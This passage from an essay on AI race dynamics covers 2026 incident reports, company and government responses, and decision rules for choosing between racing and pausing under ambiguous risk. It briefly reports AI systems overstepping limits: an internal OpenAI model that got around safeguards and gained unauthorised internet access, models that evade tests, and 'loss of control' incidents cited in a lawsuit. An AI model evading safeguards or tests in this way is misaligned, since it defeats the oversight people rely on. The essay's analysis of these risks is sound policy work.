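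Incident reports can correct a different error, the belief that a failure is only theoretical. It is harder to compare companies by their number of incidents, because those that search more thoroughly will find more. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and a company that reported 100 might have stopped looking earlier. Lawsuits can reveal incidents that a company would not volunteer, though plaintiffs have an incentive to include doubtful cases. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

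A joint scientific assessment can help when rivals distrust each other's experts. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers nominated by some 30 governments, is one example. A joint assessment can narrow disagreements about published evidence, such as how often models evade tests, but it can't reveal what a rival is building in secret.

### What companies and governments said and did in 2026

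Statements changed quickly after the July incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because of how fast AI had advanced since the summer, as AI systems began to help build their successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

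On 30 November the calls became more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI has "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because developers and societies can change the risk. He proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. Both a company in a trust game and a company trying to burden its rivals would ask for such standards.

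Their conduct changed less. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* lists the main steps. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, and said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted it to do so. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google released new models in November.

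A sacrifice should persuade a rival more than a promise does. Suppose a state or company is 25% confident that its rival will hold back, and needs to be 31% confident, as in the running example. If 95% of committed rivals would promise restraint but so would 80% of uncommitted ones, a promise raises its confidence only to 28%. If 80% of committed rivals would delay a major project but only 40% of uncommitted ones would, a delay raises it to 40%, which is enough. Whether Anthropic's six weeks count as a sacrifice depends on how much of that time its smaller experiments recover, which outsiders can't easily judge.

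The American government has produced agreements but few obligations. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the September accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports no new laws or real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

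Existing law may discourage companies from sharing their plans. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in September accuses the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, at paying subscribers' expense. Amodei has asked for limited exemptions from antitrust law so that companies can cooperate on safety.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These are mostly ways to share information about danger, not capability. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they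 had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Without a text or a means of checking, the agreement shows what the leaders were willing to say but is very little evidence of what their armed forces will do.

### Whether a serious accident would bring agreement

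Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects that mistakes by military AI will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or worsen a war. Tan, by contrast, argues that a smaller disaster would not slow a race unless it led to new rules.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The attack on Hugging Face did little tangible damage, yet within two months the heads of rival companies were publicly calling for a slower pace, and two of those companies later delayed or paused training. A worse accident might push them to do more. But despite their alarm, the companies and governments have not adopted binding rules, which Tan thinks would be needed.

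Rivals can't learn much from an accident if the country responsible hides it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the secret weapons programme continued. Even a public accident might not bring agreement if each side blamed the other's carelessness, since each could then conclude that the world would be safer if it won the AI race. Agreement is more likely if both sides accept that their own systems could fail in the same way. An incident channel would help them accept this only if investigators on both sides could examine the evidence, and governments could arrange that much more easily before an accident than during one.

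## Deciding when the probabilities are in doubt

Outside evaluators and incident reports can narrow the range of plausible risks, but a government may have to choose between racing and pausing while the range is still wide. Economists use the term ambiguity for not knowing which probabilities are right, as opposed to not knowing which outcome will occur. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives the example of a 70-year-old smoker who enters his details into five online calculators and gets estimates of his ten-year risk of heart disease that range from 25% to 53%. The calculators disagree even though they draw on the records of many patients, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to draw on.

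### One choice and three possible risks

Take the two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race again, with a harm ratio (C) of 4, and suppose the rival pauses. As before, pausing is worth 0.50, and a state that races wins 82% of the time. Unlike in the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the speed advantage here stays the same whatever the risk. If *r* is the chance that the state loses control of its AI after racing and winning, racing is worth

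0.82 × [(1 − *r*) − 4*r*] = 0.82 × (1 − 5*r*).

This equals 0.50 when *r* is about 7.8%, so the state should race if the risk is lower than that and pause if it is higher. But its advisers disagree about whether the risk is 1%, 15% or 40%, and the state gives these estimates weights of 80%, 15% and 5%. Regret, in the last two columns, is how much worse a choice is than the best choice for that level of risk.

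| Risk | Weight | Pausing | Racing | Regret from pausing | Regret from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.50 | −0.82 | 0 | 1.32 |

The expected value of racing is 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.82, or 0.61, so by the standard rule the state should race. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that people whose choices satisfy some appealing axioms must act as if they were maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. Gilboa and Marinacci object that the axioms don't specify which probabilities to use. Raising the weight on the 40% risk from 5% to 12%, and lowering the weight on the 1% risk from 80% to 73%, would reduce the value of racing to 0.50, and nobody can reliably tell a 5% weight from a 12% one.

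The earlier defence of rough estimates also applies here, because a state that pauses is acting as if the average risk were above 7.8%, whether or not it has chosen any weights.

### Judging by the worst case

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each containing 100 balls. One has 50 black balls and 50 white ones, and nobody knows the mixture of black and white in the other. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single set of probabilities can justify this preference, because black and white would each need less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

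In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler offered a rule that allows such choices. The decision-maker considers a set of probabilities, works out each option's expected payoff under each, and judges the option by the lowest result. They derived the rule from axioms, one of which is that a mixture of two equally attractive bets is at least as good as either. For example, splitting a stake between black and white in the second urn hedges the bet and guarantees half the prize.

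If the set includes all three risks, racing is worth −0.82 at worst and pausing 0.50, so the state should pause. Savage had already attacked judging by the worst case. Teaching material from cemmap, a British research centre for economic statistics, quotes him as calling it "ultra-pessimistic" and complaining that in some cases no amount of evidence would change the decision. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds this problem in choices between an existing treatment and a new one, where the rule keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show. In the race, a state that judged by the worst risk would keep pausing after any number of reassuring tests, as long as they didn't rule out the 40% risk.

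If the state considers a set of weightings instead of a set of risks, its rule is still cautious, but evidence can change its decision. Suppose the state thinks the weight on the 40% risk could be anything from 2% to 15%, and keeps the weight on the 15% risk at 15%. Under the worst of these weightings, racing is worth 0.45, so the state pauses. Its AI then passes a test that it would be three times as likely to pass if the risk were 1% as if the risk were 15% or 40%. After the state updates every weighting, racing is worth at least 0.64, so the state should race.

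Gilboa and Marinacci give a similar reply to the charge that the rule is "almost paranoid". The set reflects how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty as well as the evidence, so it need not contain every probability the evidence allows. This makes the rule less extreme, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a government that pauses has worse information than its rival or is more cautious.

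The worst-case rule has a different problem when one possibility is terrible whatever the state does. If a third country's AI might destroy everyone, pausing and racing both have a worst case of −4, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that a decision-maker can avoid this problem by ignoring circumstances in which payoffs are always lower than in all others, and that doing so doesn't violate the axioms usually given for the rule.

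### Minimising regret

Savage suggested choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, the largest regret is 0.28 for pausing and 1.32 for racing, so the state should pause. This rule is less pessimistic because it counts missed gains as well as losses, and a danger that no choice can reduce causes no regret. But it still does not use the weights, so the state would pause even if the 40% risk had a weight of one in a million.

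The best-known objection, which the statistician Herman Chernoff made in 1954, is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose the risk of racing is either 1% or 15%, and someone proposes a crash programme that would win 95% of the time at twice that risk.

| | Low risk | High risk | Largest regret without the crash programme | Largest regret with it |
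|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Race | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Crash programme | 0.86 | −0.48 | – | 0.98 |

Including the crash programme among the options changes what the state should do from pausing to racing, even though nobody recommends the crash programme itself. An official who wanted to race could exploit this by adding a reckless plan to the list.

Defenders of the rule can reply that regret measures missed opportunities, and a new option creates another opportunity to miss. That is reasonable if the crash programme is feasible, so a government using the rule should first agree on which options are feasible.

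### Disliking ambiguity by degrees

Between expected value and the worst case there are many possible degrees of caution. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, provide a way to choose among them. The decision-maker gives each possible risk a weight, as in the example, and works out the expected payoff for each. Before averaging, it transforms those payoffs with a function φ that makes bad results count for more. It prefers the option with the highest value of

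*μ*₁φ(*V*₁) + *μ*₂φ(*V*₂) + *μ*₃φ(*V*₃),

where the *μ*s are the weights and the *V*s the expected payoffs. One convenient choice is φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−α*x*)/α, in which a larger α means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. The table converts the results back to the original scale, so the state should race when the figure is above 0.50.

| α | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.61 | Race |
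| 0.5 | 0.57 | Race |
| 1 | 0.51 | Race |
| 2 | 0.32 | Pause |
| 5 | −0.22 | Pause |
| Unlimited | −0.82 | Pause |

The choice changes when α is just above 1. Two governments with the same beliefs could therefore disagree because one dislikes ambiguity more, and this model separates that disagreement from a dispute about the evidence.

The main drawback, as Gilboa and Marinacci point out, is that the decision-maker has to supply probabilities for the probabilities. A government that doubts whether the risk is 1% may doubt the 80% weight just as much. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the weights to a manager's judgement of how credible different experts are, which people make anyway when they take advice. They add that people may want to act more cautiously on such a weight than on an ordinary probability, because a 20% guess that a certain expert is right rests on much less solid information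 than a 20% chance in a lottery.

### Choices that hold up across models

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a related rule for people who have a best model but fear it is wrong. As Gilboa and Marinacci describe it, an imaginary opponent can replace the decision-maker's probabilities with worse ones, but incurs a penalty that grows the further the new probabilities are from the originals.

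In the example, if the penalty is the distance between the two sets of weights, measured by relative entropy, the opponent would change the weights from 80%, 15% and 5% to about 61%, 20% and 19%. Racing is then worth 0.36, and adding the penalty of 0.14 brings its value to just over 0.50, the same as in the smooth model at α = 1. A smaller penalty for changing the weights would shift the choice towards pausing.

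Planners who use robust decision making try many models, look for a choice that does tolerably well in most of them, and often look for new options too. Suppose the state spends some months on tests that reveal the risk, then races only if it is 1%, and the delay lowers its chance of winning the race from 82% to 70%. This plan is worth about 0.67 if the risk is 1% and 0.50 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.63, slightly better than racing at once. Its worst case is as good as that of pausing, and its largest regret is only 0.11.

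The plan depends on how reliable the tests are and how long the rival holds off. If the tests had a one-in-five chance of passing an AI with a 40% risk, the plan's payoff in that case would fall from 0.50 to 0.26. If the delay cut the chance of winning below 67%, racing at once would have the higher expected value. If the rival resumed development as soon as the state did, none of these numbers would apply.

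Critics can object that choosing which models to include, and what counts as tolerable, is as subjective as choosing probabilities. A government could leave out every model in which its preferred policy fails. But others can inspect the list, add what is missing, and see which assumptions affect the decision. In the original choice between pausing and racing, advisers do not need to agree on whether the risk is 15% or 40%, because both figures are above the 7.8% threshold.

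### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

People may dislike risk even when they know the probabilities. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, someone chooses between a good prize for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of that prize, a 10% chance of a better one and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain prize. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of the good prize and a 10% chance of the better one, many take the chance at the better one. If the good prize is worth 1, the first choice implies that the better prize is worth less than 1.1, while the second implies that it is worth more. The philosopher Lara Buchak considers such preferences reasonable and rejects the standard theory because it rules them out, according to a review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

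Buchak's theory, which she defends against two critics in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, allows people to give more weight to an option's worse outcomes. An option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement, with each improvement multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In her example, a cautious person squares those probabilities. Such a person can make both of Allais's choices if the better prize is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much as the smaller one.

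With the state's weights, the average risk is about 5%. Racing then leads to catastrophe 4.1% of the time, a safe loss 18.2% and a safe win 77.6%. The values are

Racing: −4 + 0.959² × 4 + 0.776² × 1 = 0.28

Pausing: 0 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.25

So a state this averse to risk should race, because pausing is also a gamble, with an even chance of defeat. A more cautious state, one that cubed the probabilities, would pause, since it would value racing at about −0.01 and pausing at about 0.13.

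An easy mistake is to treat 0.78, 0.20 and −0.82 as final outcomes and pausing as a certain 0.50. Squaring the probabilities would then give 0.47 for racing, and the state would pause. The philosopher Rachael Briggs raises a general form of this difficulty. In expected-value calculations, people can replace part of a complicated gamble with a single number, but in Buchak's theory that part has no fixed value. Buchak accepts that her theory has drawbacks but maintains that people who follow it can still simplify their decisions in natural ways.

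Briggs's other objection is that caution can lead a person to refuse free information. Suppose a cautious person prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2, and someone offers her information and a small bonus before she chooses. She knows that whatever she learns, she will then prefer gamble 2. To avoid switching, she refuses the information and the bonus and takes gamble 1. She would have done better to accept them and take gamble 1 anyway. A government might similarly refuse a free safety test because it feared how a later government would react to the result.

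Buchak replies that if a person can't control her future choices, she never had the option of taking the bonus and then choosing gamble 1. If she can control them, she should make a plan and stick to it. For states, that probably means a law or treaty that binds later governments.

Rules for deciding under ambiguity face the same complaint. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads people to avoid information and to care about sunk costs, which most economists would call absurd. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown.

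Buchak's critics also doubt that her theory explains Allais's choices, the case that made it attractive. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that the theory applies only when the outcomes describe everything the person cares about, and that Allais's choices are then hard to explain with it. They reject two replies that Buchak made in 2017.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

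When C is 4, the state should accept a 1% risk. But if its speed advantage is fixed, the highest risk worth accepting is about 0.39/(1 + C), which shrinks as the harm C grows. When C is one million, that limit is about 1 in 2.6 million. If C has no upper limit, for instance because it counts everyone who might ever live, even a one-in-a-trillion risk could be enough to make the state pause.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows how such reasoning can be exploited. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is extremely unlikely to keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

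Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any guaranteed benefit, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments uses a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of a prize and makes the prize vastly better. If every trade is an improvement, the last option must be better than the first, even though the chance of winning is now minute. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must identify a trade that is not an improvement.

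Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present this as a paradox in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with a 99.9% chance of working, then one for a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the chance of any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹. The person could avoid this by refusing some trade, however large the gain, or by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find both positions hard to accept, along with the view that the person should make every trade.

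In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people may treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The obvious objection is that small risks add up. With Buffon's threshold, a developer could ignore a 1-in-20,000 risk of catastrophe from each new AI system, but after 1,000 such systems the total risk would be almost 5%. A defender can reply that the threshold should apply to the whole policy of releasing systems, but then someone has to decide what counts as a single policy.

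Most published estimates of AI risk are far too large for this dispute to matter. Even the lowest expert median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results, 0.08% for slow progress up to 2030, is eight times Buffon's threshold. The case for restraint also does not depend on a very large C. Jones's work implies values of about 2.4 to 19. In this example, the highest risk worth accepting is 11% at the low end of that range and 2% at the high end.

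The dispute can still matter for smaller decisions. In an earlier example, shorter testing added 2.4 percentage points to the chance of releasing a flawed system. If one flawed release in a million led to catastrophe, the shorter tests would add a risk of about 1 in 40 million. A company might reasonably wonder whether to count that risk. The dispute also matters for people who think the total risk is minuscule, as some answers in the "1 in X" format implied.

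### When worst cases conflict

A state that judges by the worst case has to decide which outcomes to fear. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced plans for superintelligence and investments of over $53 billion. Both groups were warning of a disaster, but the American Enterprise Institute feared losing the race to China more than losing control of the technology.

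The next table applies the worst-case rule to a state that, like advocates of racing, fears a rival's safe victory could be much worse than 0. A catastrophe is still worth −4, and the rival still pauses.

| Highest risk considered | Worst value of a rival's victory | Pausing at worst | Racing at worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.82 | Pause |
| 15% | −2 | −0.50 | −0.16 | Race |
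| 40% | −2 | −0.50 | −1.18 | Pause |
| 40% | −5 | −2.00 | −1.73 | Race |

If the risk could be as high as 40%, the state should race only if it values the rival's victory below about −4.1, meaning it considers that outcome slightly worse than the catastrophe. If it is sure the risk is no higher than 15%, the threshold rises to −0.9. A government that cites caution as a reason to race should therefore say how bad it thinks defeat would be and how high a risk it has considered.

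Caution can also mean leaving things as they are. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule by which people change course only if the new option is better under every probability they take seriously. In the original example, racing is better if the risk is 1% and pausing is better if it is 15%, so a state following this rule would continue with whichever it was already doing. Gilboa and Marinacci think the rule describes organisations rather well, though many theorists consider it less than rational.

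Two cautious states can make each other worse off. Suppose both know that the risk is 15% and value the other's victory at −2. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets about −1.03 if both race, compared with −0.50 if both pause. But if a treaty credibly protected the loser, so that defeat was worth 0 again, they would be back in a trust game, and each could pause if it was at least 31% confident that the other would too.
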